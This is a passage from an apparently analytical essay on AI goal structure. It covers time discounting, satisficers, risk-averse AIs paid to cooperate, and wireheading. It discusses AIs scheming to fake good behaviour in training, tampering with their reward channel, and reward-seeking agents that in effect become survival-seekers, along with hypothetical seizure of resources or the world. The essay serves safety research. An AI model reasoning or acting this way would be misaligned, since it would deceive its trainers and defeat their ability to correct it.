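That would make the last row of the vocabulary table more plausible, but representing the number 1,000 in a text is very different from valuing 1,000 paperclips, and a logarithmic goal is still open-ended. To decide between the other rows, we would need to measure how compactly a system can represent "some" compared with "how many", and nobody appears to have measured this for goals.

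## Whether an endless horizon is simpler than a short one

A cap on the number of paperclips adds a few bits to a goal, but a time limit may not. Although "make paperclips until Friday" is longer than "make paperclips", the shorter phrase leaves out how this week's paperclips count against next year's. Any goal that covers more than one moment needs a rule for that, and the common rules differ in how much information it takes to specify them.

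### Six rules and one investment

Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 at every step, but could instead earn nothing for 10 steps and then 3 at every step afterwards. Taking this trade is resource-seeking in its simplest form, since the agent gives up reward now for greater means later. Whether it takes the trade depends on how its goal treats time. The table assumes that no single reward exceeds some ceiling.

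| Rule | What the description adds | Is the total finite? | Where "now" or a date enters | When the agent invests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add up all rewards | nothing | not if rewards keep coming | nowhere | the rule gives no answer |
| Long-run average | a division and a limit | yes, but the average may never settle | nowhere | always |
| Discount factor γ | a multiplication and the number γ | yes | nowhere that affects choices | if γ is above about 0.896 |
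| Fixed end date | the date | yes | the end date | if more than 15 steps remain |
| Next reward only | a way to pick out the present step | yes | "now" | never |
| Value at one moment | the moment | yes | the moment | if the moment is more than 10 steps away |

Under a discount factor γ, a reward t steps away counts γ^t times as much as one now. Earning 1 forever is worth 1 + γ + γ² + ... = 1/(1 − γ), and the investment is worth 3γ^10/(1 − γ). Investing is better when 3γ^10 > 1, which requires γ above about 0.896. At γ = 0.5, the investment is worth only 3/1,024 of what the agent would give up. As in Bostrom's calculation about space probes, the starting step cancels out, so the goal can be defined without a starting time.

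If the agent can repeat the investment on the same terms, tripling its income each time, then below the threshold of 0.896 it never invests. Above the threshold, each further round makes the total larger, so the agent keeps investing and never collects. It does stop and collect if the returns flatten out. *Why wait?* (2026) considers a reward that grows in proportion to the time waited. With a discount rate of 5% per unit of time, the best time to collect it is after 20 units.

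Hutter (2006) argues in *General Discounting versus Average Reward* that a discount factor only appears to avoid the choice of an end date. He defines an agent's effective horizon as the number of steps that carry half of the remaining weight. For a factor of 0.95 that is about 14 steps, and he says such an agent will not plan more than about 10 to 20 steps ahead. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) allows a stricter measure, the number of steps that hold all but a chosen fraction of the weight. With a fraction of 1%, the same agent's horizon is 90 steps. Both horizons are bounded, and some tasks will need a longer one.

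The long-run average has no such horizon. An agent that maximizes it would give up a million steps of reward to raise its reward per step permanently from 1 to 1.001. Discounting approaches this behaviour as γ nears 1. Multiplied by 1 − γ, the investment's discounted value is 2.71 at γ = 0.99 and 2.97 at γ = 0.999, close to its long-run average of 3. *A Computationally Efficient Algorithm for Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward Linear MDPs* (2025) uses this to solve average-reward problems with discounted methods.

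Discounting can also come from the agent's circumstances. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) points out that a discount factor of γ suits a process that ends with probability 1 − γ at each step, such as a robot that may break down. A robot that values every step equally but has a 50% chance of breaking down at each one would turn down the investment, just like an agent with a factor of 0.5. Unlike that agent, it would gain from making a breakdown less likely, and it would start to invest if it became sturdy enough. Impatience is therefore a more dependable limit when it is part of the goal.

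### One clause fewer

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) suggest in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* that trained systems may acquire far-reaching goals if goals with fewer restrictions are simpler to represent. For example, "follow instructions" has one restriction fewer than "follow instructions up to a particular time step".

They also point out that neural networks trained on algorithmic tasks often solve longer instances than those in their training data, and that people who evolved to want their neighbours' approval may seek it from strangers or later generations. The result about networks is weaker support than it looks, because a system can work for longer when a task requires it without caring what happens after the task.

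The argument works best for two goals that differ only in an end date. It works less well against "take the best immediate reward", which involves no sum over time and which an agent can pursue without a model of anything beyond the next step. That goal does need a way to refer to "now". In a program that receives one input at a time, this takes almost no extra code, since "now" is whatever has just arrived. In a language of positions, times and kinds of matter, "now" is one date among very many, and a programmer would have to specify it. If the 16-symbol toy language had symbols for "now" and for "sum over all steps", "reward now" and "sum reward" would each take 8 bits.

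Part of the short-sighted agent's advantage also comes from its planner rather than its goal. A system that already models the future for other purposes saves little by ignoring it.

### The price of a working endless goal

The plain endless sum is the shortest of the far-sighted rules, but it can't rank the two options in the example because both add up to infinity. Comparing running totals favors investing, since the investor pulls ahead after step 15 and stays ahead, and this rule needs no extra number. In other cases, though, the lead can keep switching forever. Hutter describes a sequence of rewards with one 1, two 0s, four 1s, eight 0s and so on, doubling each time. Its running average keeps swinging between one third and two thirds, so its total is sometimes ahead of a steady half a point per step and sometimes behind. Neither running totals nor the long-run average can rank the two.

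Even where the totals are finite, an endless horizon can lead an agent never to act, which Hutter sums up as "immortal agents are lazy". In Wyeth and Hutter's button example, an agent with a known last step would press the button at that step, but one with no last step waits forever and gets nothing.

A discount factor solves these problems for bounded rewards, but the description then has to include a number. Suppose the factor is n/(n + 1), and n is written in binary with one zero in front for each digit after the first. The factor 1/2 then takes 1 bit and 9/10 takes 7. Factors from 1/2 to 8/9 are all too low for the investment, and they hold 88% of the weight under a simplicity prior, so most discounting agents would decline. This result depends on the offer, since an agent with a factor of 1/2 would accept if the later income were 1,025 a step instead of 3. It also depends on whether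 a step lasts a second or a year.

Some discount rules need no such number. Hutter discusses one that gives step k the weight 1/(k(k + 1)), which is 1/2 for the first step, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third. The weights add up to 1, so the total is finite. The effective horizon at step k is k, so the agent becomes more patient as it ages. It would refuse the investment at step 1 and accept it at any step after the fifth. Hutter sees some appeal in a rule that avoids choosing a time scale, and observes that people of age k don't seem to plan much more than k years ahead. This may be the best candidate for a goal that is far-sighted, well defined and short to describe, although the description has to include when the agent's first step was.

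A goal with no end date isn't necessarily open-ended. "Get the door open" gives a reward once, whenever the door opens, so the total reward is finite even without discounting. The agent may still care about the distant future if the door is hard to open.

### Goals that outlast training

*Scheming AIs* (2023), a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, examines whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training to gain power. Carlsmith defines an episode as the stretch of calendar time over which the training signal responds to the consequences of an action. A system that cares about what happens after the episode may have a motive to deceive its trainers, so he considers which horizons training would produce and where a goal that extends past the episode could come from.

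His basic reason for expecting one is that "goals don't come with temporal limitations by default". A model trained to solve maths problems in five minutes might naturally learn the goal "solve the problem I've been given", which doesn't make the model indifferent to whether the problem gets solved in the sixth minute. Making it indifferent would take extra work, which developers may not know how to do or want to do.

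Carlsmith adds that a model may not measure time as people do. It may count simulated steps, words of text or keystrokes, which need not match calendar time because training may pause or a user may take a day to reply. A model that has learned to finish within 100 keystrokes has a limit on keystrokes but not on calendar time. He thinks this makes goals that reach beyond the episode more likely, because confining a goal to the episode means confining it to a stretch of calendar time.

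However, training gives no direct reward for caring about later events, and it penalizes a model that sacrifices present reward for them. If the maths model spends its five minutes writing a letter that urges the world to solve the problem within a century, it scores badly. Trainers can also test for such goals by offering a model that collects gold coins a choice between coins in this episode and more coins later, then training against the choice to wait. Carlsmith thinks this should often work before a model understands that it is in training. A model that does understand may take the coins now so that its trainers don't change its goal.

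He also considers whether training could lengthen a short horizon because a model with long-term plans would cooperate better with training and earn more reward. Gradient descent makes tiny changes, each of which has to improve the reward, and extending the horizon of a model's curiosity by a few minutes may not do so. He similarly doubts that a small change to the brain of someone who wants to spend the evening with his family would make him care about the distant future. But he doesn't rule it out, since small steps in a space with very many dimensions can have surprising results.

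A goal can be short-sighted without mentioning time. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a model wants its answer to be honest and doesn't care what the answer leads to. A goal about a single episode can also have an endless horizon. A model that cares about the reward for one episode might want the reward recorded in the database never to be edited, which would give it a reason to hold on to power indefinitely.

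Carlsmith concludes that models that scheme can probably have simpler goals than models that don't, but that the difference may be very small. A capable model needs concepts such as honesty and reward anyway, so a goal adds only a pointer to one of the concepts it already has. If it has 2^50 concepts, an average pointer takes at most 50 bits. At one parameter per bit, the simplest scheming goal would save at most about 50 parameters in a trillion-parameter model.

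Whether a saving of 50 bits is small depends on how simplicity affects training. If simpler goals help only by freeing parameters for other uses, the saving hardly matters. Under a simplicity prior, a goal that is 50 bits simpler gets about 10^15 times the weight. Carlsmith doubts the predictions that follow from such a strong preference, such as that a model trained only to collect gold coins would end up wanting to maximize hydrogen if that happened to be the simplest long-term goal. He also reports that Evan Hubinger, whose analysis he is discussing, has argued together with colleagues that minimizing the error in predicting the next word, a goal with a horizon of one word, is about as simple as the simplest long-term goals.

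### How patient language models are

Researchers have measured time preference in language models by offering them imaginary money. They often fit a hyperbolic curve, in which a sum x received after a delay d is worth x/(1 + kd) today, and a larger k means more impatience.

*LLM economicus?* (2024) found that every model it tested was more impatient than people, using sums of up to $1,000 and delays from one month to 50 years. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) found models more patient than people on a standard questionnaire of 27 choices between money now and more money later. The models' discount rate, k, was below 0.005, against about 0.013 for people. If k is a daily rate, $100 a year away is worth about $17 today to the people and at least $35 to the models. The two studies used different models and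 questions, so the change may not be a trend.

The shape of the discount curve matters too. *Utility Engineering* (2025) asked models to choose between $1,000 now and other sums up to 60 months later. A hyperbolic curve fitted GPT-4o's choices closely, while an exponential curve, which corresponds to a constant discount factor, fitted poorly. Across models, the hyperbolic fit improved with scale. If extended forever, this curve sets no bound on the future, because the weights 1/(1 + kd), where d is the delay, add up to infinity for any k. An agent that compared running totals under it would eventually find the 10-step investment worthwhile, however impatient it was. But choices about hypothetical payments over five years are poor evidence of what a model would do over centuries.

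Many language models don't have a stable time preference to measure. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) varied delays and premiums on sums of roughly $25 to $85 and found that most models' choices did not follow an orderly discounting pattern. Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, tested 12 models on choices such as 20 cents in one week or 20 cents in four weeks. Their method could only assign discount factors between 0.62 and 0.95, so it could not have detected extreme patience. They also told the models to be future-oriented or present-oriented. Only DeepSeek-reasoner's and Grok-3-mini's discount factors shifted by close to the maximum of 0.33, and GPT-4o became more impatient when told to think of the future.

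Rios-Sialer and colleagues also checked whether models could respect a deadline. Their 960 prompts offered a choice between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum, from $100,000 to $500,000, in ten years. When the money had to arrive within one to five years, only the smaller sum would come in time. Qwen3-4B, the small model they studied most closely, still chose the larger sum about half the time, depending on the order of the options. Of the 30 models tested, only leading commercial ones, including the Claude family, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose correctly at least 95% of the time.

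Researchers found that Qwen3-4B represents time horizons from seconds to centuries in ordered clusters. Adding a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity multiplied the odds of a long-term answer over a short-term one by about 3.4. If a model already represents both "an hour" and "a century", Carlsmith's reasoning about pointers suggests that a goal aimed at either would be about equally simple. This inference rests on one small model answering questions about money, and such answers may not resemble a model's own goals.

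### A test that would tell more

Carlsmith's coin example could serve as a measurement as well as a safeguard. Researchers could train many copies of a system on short episodes in which "get coins now" and "get coins over all time" earn the same reward. They could then offer each copy something like the 10-step investment, with returns that arrive after the episode ends. If most copies accepted, training would seem to leave time limits out by default. The smallest return a copy accepted would give an estimate of its discount factor, and running the simulation at different speeds would show whether its limit was in steps or in calendar time. The copies would have to be too limited to know they were in training, because otherwise a refusal might be strategic.

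This would show which horizon a training procedure favours, but influences other than simplicity could produce the result. To isolate how much complexity the time clause adds, researchers could take a trained system and find the smallest adjustment that adds a time limit to its goal, then the smallest one that removes it. If adding a limit consistently meant changing more parameters than removing one, across different kinds of network, that would support the argument that an endless horizon is simpler because it needs one clause fewer.

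## Whether a limited goal limits the appetite for resources

Some writers on AI risk would be only mildly reassured if most simple goals turned out to have limits. In their view, agents gather resources because they maximize, whether or not the goal has a limit.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to make exactly one million paperclips. Suppose its utility is 1 if there are exactly a million and 0 otherwise. It can keep checking its count. If it is 99.9% sure that the count is right, and could build an inspection system that would find and correct 999 errors out of 1,000, the system would raise its chance of success from 0.999 to 0.999999. The gain is only 0.000999, but if using resources has no downside for the agent, it has no reason to decline. A second, identical inspection would add 0.000000999. An endless series would add only 0.001 in total, but every inspection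 would add something.

Repeating an inspection doesn't help with errors that every inspection shares. If the agent thinks there is a one in a billion chance that its cameras are misleading it, more photographs from them won't reassure it. It would need different instruments, more computing power to think about what it might have missed, or guards against anyone who might take a paperclip away. An agent with a goal that one small factory can satisfy could therefore seek far more resources than the factory requires, although the example doesn't show how much more.

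### Settling for good enough

One remedy is to build a satisficer, an agent that accepts any plan that is good enough. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011) describes one whose utility is the number of paperclips and whose target is an expected utility of 9. Once it is 90% sure that it has built ten paperclips, it has met its target and stops building and counting.

Armstrong argues that a satisficer may not remain one. Whatever its plan, it could instead turn itself into a maximizer and let the maximizer find a plan. The maximizer would do at least as well in expected utility, and for a system that can rewrite itself, becoming a maximizer may be easier than carrying out a complicated plan.

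A commenter gave an example in which a satisficer can reach its target only by becoming a maximizer. Sally, a satisficer whose target is 9, is on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she refuses those, she gets 10. Sally knows she would accept the 9 because it meets her target, so her expected utility before the toss is 8.5. A maximizer would hold out for the 10, which gives an expected utility of 9. Another commenter pointed out that Sally wouldn't need to rewrite herself if she chose her whole strategy in advance. Armstrong agreed, and concluded that a satisficer that did this would often behave like a maximizer anyway.

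Other commenters thought Armstrong had put the limit in the wrong place. His satisficer cares whether the average number of paperclips reaches 9, so a 10^(−100) chance of 10^101 paperclips would satisfy it, since the average is 10. An agent that caps the number of paperclips at 9 in each outcome, and then takes the average, would value that gamble at almost nothing and make nine paperclips instead. This agent has no reason to become a maximizer of its utility function, because it already is one, but it has the same reason as Bostrom's agent to keep checking its count. Armstrong's satisficer avoids the endless checking because it settles for less than it could get, but settling for less may also give it a reason to rewrite itself.

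Armstrong also considered requiring the satisficer never to let its expected utility fall below the target. He thought it would then blind itself or switch itself off as soon as it reached the target, so that no new information could lower its estimate.

A satisficer also needs a way to choose among plans that are good enough. Suppose 1,000 plans would each produce nine paperclips. Ten use the wire on the desk, and the other 990 begin by acquiring money or machines, because these open up more routes to the target. A satisficer that picks at random will start by acquiring resources 99% of the time, even though it gains nothing by doing so. Some of the power-seeking theorems cover this kind of satisficer as well as maximizers. But a satisficer that tries short plans first will probably use the wire.

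One commenter thought the real danger was that a satisficer might build a maximizing machine, because that is often a simple way to meet a target. The machine could keep running after the target was met.

### What a ceiling does to risk

Bostrom's example assumes that an agent gives up nothing to get extra resources. In practice, it might have to risk what it already has, and then the shape of its utility function matters a lot. An agent with utility 1 − e^(−n/1000) for n paperclips should stake s of them on a prize only if its chance of winning is above 1 − e^(−s/1000), however large the prize. The table compares this agent with two others. Each holds 10,000 paperclips, is sure of the count, and could win a trillion more.

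| Paperclips at stake | Utility n accepts if the chance is above | Utility 1 − e^(−n/1000) accepts if the chance is above | Utility min(n, 10,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100 billion | 1% | never accepts |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 63% | never accepts |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 99.995% | never accepts |

A larger prize would make the first agent accept even worse odds, but it would make no practical difference to the second, whose utility can never rise above 1. The second agent would still accept free paperclips, because its goal is open-ended. A ceiling on utility therefore makes an agent much less willing to take risks for more, though it will still take easy gains.

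Bostrom's agent is also cautious once it has its million paperclips. If it is 99.9% sure it has met its goal, and a failed attempt to seize a steelworks would lead people to destroy the paperclips, it should try only if it is more than 99.9% sure of winning. If it has not yet made any paperclips and expects people to switch it off, it has nothing to lose, so even a small chance of winning is worth taking.

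Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, argued in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* (2010) that Omohundro's drives are less threatening when an AI could plausibly defeat humanity but can't be confident of doing so. A lower chance of success gives the AI less reason to start a conflict, since it has to compare cooperation with the expected outcome of fighting. If we can't build AI systems that are reliably safe, he suggested, we might still reduce the danger by building ones whose demands for resources we can meet without giving up much.

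Shulman's *Risk-averse preferences as AGI safety technique* went further, arguing that very different utility functions lead to risk aversion about resources, apart from a narrow class of exceptions. This is plausible for an agent that uses its best opportunities first. But an agent that values each paperclip equally, and can make the same number from every tonne of steel, is not risk-averse about steel. Goals that add up some quantity over the whole world, which Ngo regards as the simplest, tend to work the same way. If Ngo is right, simple goals may be over-represented among Shulman's exceptions.

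### Paying an agent to cooperate

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, proposes that AI companies train AI systems to be risk-averse about resources and then pay them, so that a system with the wrong goals has something to lose by rebelling.

Suppose an AI thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of giving it the whole universe. If its utility is proportional to resources, people would have to offer it more than half the universe to get it to cooperate. Suppose instead that its utility is 1 − e^(−0.01w), where w is its wealth in dollars. It thinks there is a 51% chance that people will pay what they promise, and it expects to get nothing if they don't. It prefers a payment of x to rebellion if 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5, which requires x to be above 100 × ln 51, or about $393. An offer of $394 is therefore enough, and Forethought converts this to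 a wage of about 10 cents a day.

Economists call this constant absolute risk aversion, because the agent's attitude to a gamble doesn't change as it gets richer. An agent 10,000 times less risk-averse would need about $3.94 million, which Forethought thinks could still be worthwhile for a very capable system. Too much risk aversion causes a different problem. An AI with the utility function above would prefer a 51% chance of $394 to a 99% chance of successfully stealing $10, but one about seven times as risk-averse would steal the $10.

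Unlike Armstrong's satisficer, this agent already maximizes an ordinary expected utility, so turning itself into a maximizer would not change its choices. Forethought also argues that repeated choices won't undermine the agent's caution, because if it would refuse each gamble in a series of independent gambles, it would refuse the whole series.

The proposal works only if the AI thinks payment is more likely than a successful rebellion. If an AI is almost certain it would win, perhaps no credible promise would be enough. Forethought accepts this, and hopes that less powerful systems can help with safety research before such an AI exists. It also accepts that a risk-averse AI still prefers more resources to fewer. *Can the AI be satisfied*, part of the online supplement to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, emphasizes that the pursuit of easy gains can do a lot of harm. People destroy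 chimpanzee habitat even though we have plenty of land, because we can keep our land and take theirs too. Similarly, an AI that could use the resources of other planets might still take Earth's. A ceiling protects us from this only if taking our resources is risky for the AI or requires substantial effort or resources.

A ceiling on how good an outcome can be also doesn't limit how bad one can be. Suppose an AI's score is the number of blue paperclips minus the number of red ones, and it applies the same curve to the score. It would rather have no paperclips than accept a one in 100 million chance of 2,000 red ones, however many blue ones it would otherwise get. An agent this afraid of disasters might seize power to prevent them. Forethought replies that the agent could use a payment to make disasters less severe, which it would value almost as much as preventing them. But Forethought advises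 against giving such an AI the goal of maximizing welfare without constraints, since the AI might try to drive humanity extinct to rule out an even worse future.

The limit must also apply to everything the agent cares about. Suppose an AI is risk-averse about a score that its trainers control, but also values paperclips in proportion to their number. Its caution about the score would do little to stop it from risking everything for a galaxy of paperclips. Forethought therefore recommends training AIs to be risk-averse about real resources such as money and computing power. An AI that valued paperclips in this way, and understood what money could buy, would not be risk-averse about money. Successfully training it to be so would probably also change what it ultimately values.

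Forethought considers a risk-averse goal intuitively only slightly more complex than a risk-neutral one, but says it is hard to predict which would be simpler on formal measures. If training worked like a simplicity prior, the curve's 16 extra bits in the toy language would be a large disadvantage, although people can also train for the curve directly.

Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026) applies a similar idea to goals that AIs already have. Some unintended preferences take few resources to satisfy, and refusing to satisfy them can turn a cooperative situation into an adversarial one. The post argues that developers should consider satisfying such preferences as long as they haven't caught the AI behaving dangerously and doing so wouldn't make the AI much less useful or risk giving it more ambitious goals.

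### Risk aversion in trained models

Language models already show some risk aversion in answers about money. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) measured the risk premium, roughly the share of a gamble's average value that a model would give up for certainty. The premium for Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash rose from about 5% at the lowest stakes to about 15% at $10 million. Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 10% to 24%, while the smaller open model Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick stayed close to risk-neutral at all stakes. The paper suggests that the leading models may have copied human caution from their training data, or that later training made them more careful at higher stakes.

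An agent with utility 1 − e^(−0.01w), where w is its gain in dollars, would accept $70 in cash instead of an even chance of $10 million. This is far from the attitude Forethought recommends. A model with a 15% risk premium would want about $4.25 million for the same chance.

In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried to train models towards that utility function. They wrote short first-person descriptions of a risk-averse character and trained two Qwen and two Gemma models to behave as if they were always given the description. The main test asked models to choose between two options with stated probabilities. The researchers left this format out of the training and compared the results with models that other methods had trained on it.

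When the test format changed, the best character-trained version of each Qwen model chose the option the utility function recommends 90% and 95% of the time, against 46–57% for the comparison models. On Gemma, the comparison models did as well or better. The larger Gemma model also became too cautious, refusing favourable gambles on every question that tested the exact degree of risk aversion. All four models developed a stronger preference for immediate reward, although they had not been trained to.

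Forethought reports that in earlier experiments, risk aversion learned on small sums carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to astronomically large ones. But the experiments only described the large sums, and a model that refuses a hypothetical offer may still accept a real one. A model that hides its goals also has a reason to give cautious answers.

### Other ways to limit an agent

Designers can also limit an agent by penalizing it for using resources or overshooting, or by changing how it chooses among plans. The toy language shows roughly how much each method adds to the agent's description.

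| Method | What the description must add | What can still lead the agent to gather resources |
|---|---|---|
| Charge for resources used | 12 bits and a price, if there are symbols for subtraction and "resources used" | helpers or materials that the charge doesn't cover |
| Aim for exactly k | 4 bits and k | doubts about the count, or a need to protect it |
| Stay between a and b | 4 bits and two numbers | similar doubts, with more room for error |
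| Accept any plan above a threshold | a number, in the decision rule | the rule for choosing among acceptable plans |
| Quantilizer | a fraction and a reference set of plans, in the decision rule | plans in the reference set that gather resources |

The most direct way to restrain the million-paperclip agent is to penalize its use of resources. Suppose each tonne it uses lowers its utility by a millionth of a unit. Its first inspection is worthwhile only if it uses less than 999 tonnes, the second only if it uses less than about one tonne, and the third only if it uses less than a kilogram. But if the penalty were 10^(−30) per tonne, the agent could justify using up to 10^27 tonnes on inspections, about half the mass of the Sun. The designer also has to define what counts as using a resource. If the agent builds another machine and the penalty doesn't cover that machine's consumption, the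 agent can do its checking there with almost no penalty.

"Exactly k" and "between a and b" are set-point goals, which penalize an agent for making too much as well as too little. This removes any reason to make extra paperclips as insurance, but Bostrom's agent has a set-point goal and still has a reason to check its count. One of Armstrong's commenters proposed giving the agent a utility of 1 if the expected number of paperclips is between 8 and 11. Once the expected number is in that range, the agent gains nothing from more certainty. But a gamble with a 10^(−100) chance of 10^101 paperclips has an expected number of 10, so the agent could meet its goal with a plan that would almost certainly produce none.

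Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers in 2016. A quantilizer starts from a reference set of plans, such as those a person doing the same job might follow. It ranks them by expected utility and picks at random from the best fraction, say the top 1%. If one in a billion plans in the reference set would be disastrous, the quantilizer has at most a one in ten million chance of choosing one. This limit holds even if all the disastrous plans rank in the top 1%, and the designer doesn't need to know which plans they are.

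The guarantee weakens if the agent makes many choices one after another. After ten choices at 1%, a disastrous sequence could be up to 10^20 times more likely than in the reference set, which makes the guarantee useless. If users respond to a plan that achieves nothing by asking again until something useful happens, the risk also depends on the share of disasters among plans that get something done, which may be much higher than the share among all plans.

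A simplicity prior over goals does not directly apply to a threshold or a quantilizer's fraction, because these are part of the rule for choosing plans. "Choose the best plan" is arguably simpler than any rule that stops short of the best. But a model trained to imitate people already has something like a reference set, so a rule that stays close to that set may need little extra description.

### What would settle it

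Both views predict that an agent will take resources that are free and safe to take, if they help its goal even slightly. They differ on how often resources are free and safe, and on whether real systems keep working for tiny gains in certainty. Researchers could test the second question by giving an agent a capped task, letting it finish, and then offering it extra inspections at different prices. An agent that behaves like Bostrom's will buy an inspection whenever the gain in certainty is worth more than the price, however small the gain, while an agent that settles for good enough will stop even when inspections are free. Researchers could also let the agent hand the job to a machine without a cap, which would test whether it delegates in the way Armstrong's commenter feared.

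For risk, Forethought suggests training on gambles below $1,000 and testing on gambles up to $100,000. The tests should include both long shots and small, safe thefts, because a ceiling on an agent's goal makes long shots less attractive but may leave the agent willing to steal.

No experiment can safely offer an AI a real chance to take over the world. A very capable system's confidence that it would win depends on its rivals, the monitoring it faces and its own abilities, and tests of its goals don't measure these. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* acknowledges that satiation won't keep working once AIs are vastly more powerful than humanity. At that point even a system with a modest goal might be able to take our resources easily, and something other than the limit on its goal would have to restrain it.

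## Goals about the agent's own inputs

"Maximize your reward signal" may be even shorter than "make paperclips", at least in a language with a symbol for the reward input.

Researchers disagree about what a capable agent would do if its goal were to maximize one of its own input signals. It might set the signal to its highest value and have no reason to do more, or it might use all the resources it could get to protect the signal.

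### AIXI in plain steps

Most of the theory starts from AIXI, Hutter's idealized reward maximizer. As *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the set-up, the agent sends out an action, the environment returns an observation and a reward, and the exchange repeats. AIXI chooses each action as follows:

1. It considers every program that could be its environment and keeps those that would have produced everything it has seen so far.
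2. It weights the remaining programs by a simplicity prior.
3. For every possible plan, including plans that depend on what it sees later, it works out the total reward each program would produce up to some horizon.
4. It averages these totals using the weights.
5. It takes the first action of the best plan, sees what happens and starts again.

Suppose the agent has pulled lever A three times and received a reward of 0.5 each time. A 10-bit program in which both levers always give 0.5 fits this record. So do two 12-bit programs, one in which lever B gives 0 and one in which it gives 1. The programs' weights are in the ratio 4 to 1 to 1, so B's expected reward is 0.5, the same as A's. If ten pulls remain, trying B once and then keeping the better lever has an expected total reward of 5.75, compared with 5 for staying with A, so AIXI tries B.

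The simplicity prior in step 2 applies to environments, not to goals. Every version of AIXI has the goal of maximizing reward, and the prior determines what it expects to cause reward. AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments, weighted by this prior, although another agent may do better in a particular environment (*From AGI to ASI*, 2026).

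Nobody can run AIXI, which Hutter describes in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) as a formal definition rather than an algorithm. He calls it parameter-free in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, but someone still has to specify a time horizon or a discounting rule.

AIXI's goal does not specify what the reward stands for. *Delusion Box*, a short forum entry, credits Yudkowsky with an early argument that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel. Its users could then no longer train it through that channel to do what they wanted.

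### Wireheading

Wireheading takes its name from experiments in which researchers stimulated animals' brains through wires. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes into rats' brains, in an area that became known as the pleasure center. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) compares such stimulation to a machine tampering with its own reward, and treats pleasure-inducing drugs as a similar case.

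In many AI systems, a computer program converts information about the world into the reward. An agent could rewrite this program so that it always returns the maximum, or falsify the information that goes into it. If the program learns from people's feedback, the agent could also influence that feedback. The paper argues that because people can easily see how such tricks would produce reward, an advanced system designed to maximize reward could in principle find them too.

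### Four agents and a delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau asked which kinds of agent would deceive themselves if they could. They imagined a "delusion box" between the agent and the world, which the agent can program to change its inputs before they reach it. They considered four agents modelled on AIXI, with different goals and horizons.

| Agent | What it values | How it treats time | Does it use the box? |
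|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | the reward input, between 0 and 1 | counts a fixed number of coming steps equally | yes, to set the reward to 1 |
| Goal-seeking | observations that show it has reached its goal, once | halves the value for each step of delay | yes, to show itself those observations |
| Prediction-seeking | correct predictions of its next input | counts a fixed number of coming steps equally | yes, to make its inputs predictable |
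| Knowledge-seeking | ruling out possible environments | counts one moment a fixed number of steps ahead | not consistently |

The reward-seeking agent may use the box without being certain that it exists. Let P be the probability it assigns to the box existing, and r the average reward per step it expects without using the box. Using the box is worth more than P per step, and doing without it is worth less than 1 − P(1 − r). The agent will therefore use the box if P exceeds 1/(2 − r), and perhaps at lower values. This threshold is about 67% if r is 0.5 and about 91% if r is 0.9, so an agent that already earns a high reward may need more evidence before it tries to cheat.

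The goal-seeking agent may need much less evidence. Each step of delay halves the value of success, so if reaching the goal honestly takes 12 steps and the box can display success in 2, success through the box is worth 1,024 times as much. The agent will therefore use the box once it thinks there is more than about one chance in 1,024 that the box works.

The knowledge-seeking agent gains little from the delusion box because it learns nothing from inputs it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau conclude that an agent of this kind may be the best suited to general intelligence. It could still seek many resources, since better instruments would usually let it rule out more possible environments.

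Ring and Orseau compare using the box to using drugs, but the reward-seeking agent doesn't lose its ability to reason. It can alter its reward and still receive the other information it needs about the world. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their observations, so they lose that information.

*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* recommends another way to avoid the box, which is to define utility over the agent's model of the environment. This requires an accurate model, but the paper argues that an agent with an inaccurate one will have simpler problems than wireheading. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while trying to dry their hair. An agent that avoids wireheading this way can still have an open-ended goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible.

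### From reward to survival

So far, nothing can take the box away from the agent or damage the agent. Ring and Orseau next let the environment read and rewrite the agent's program. They also introduced a survival agent, whose utility is 1 at each step when its original program is intact and 0 otherwise.

They considered a special case in which the only alternative to the reward-seeking agent's program is a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets its reward to 0. The reward-seeking agent can set its reward to 1 for as long as its own program survives. It therefore earns 1 exactly when the survival agent does, so the two agents have the same best policy.

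This result connects the two expectations about reward maximizers. Once the agent controls its signal, it can't increase its reward per step, but it can still lose what it has, so its goal about an input becomes, in practice, a goal of keeping part of the world as it is. Ring and Orseau present their claims as "statements" with "arguments" rather than as theorems. They expect the equivalence to hold more generally but don't prove it.

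An agent doesn't always need to take over its environment to survive. Ring and Orseau suggest that a goal-seeking agent could find a safe state by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, which could take very different amounts of resources. A survival agent may even become timid. In one of their examples, the environment deletes the agent's program for one step whenever the agent takes a certain action. The agent eventually stops taking that action permanently, even if the environment later changes and the action becomes harmless.

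### Why an agent might stare at a wall

TurnTrout gave the example of a robot meant to clean a warehouse, whose reward depends only on its observations. He thought it would probably get stuck looking at a wall in some way that earned a high reward. The robot would not need money, more computers or other galaxies to do this.

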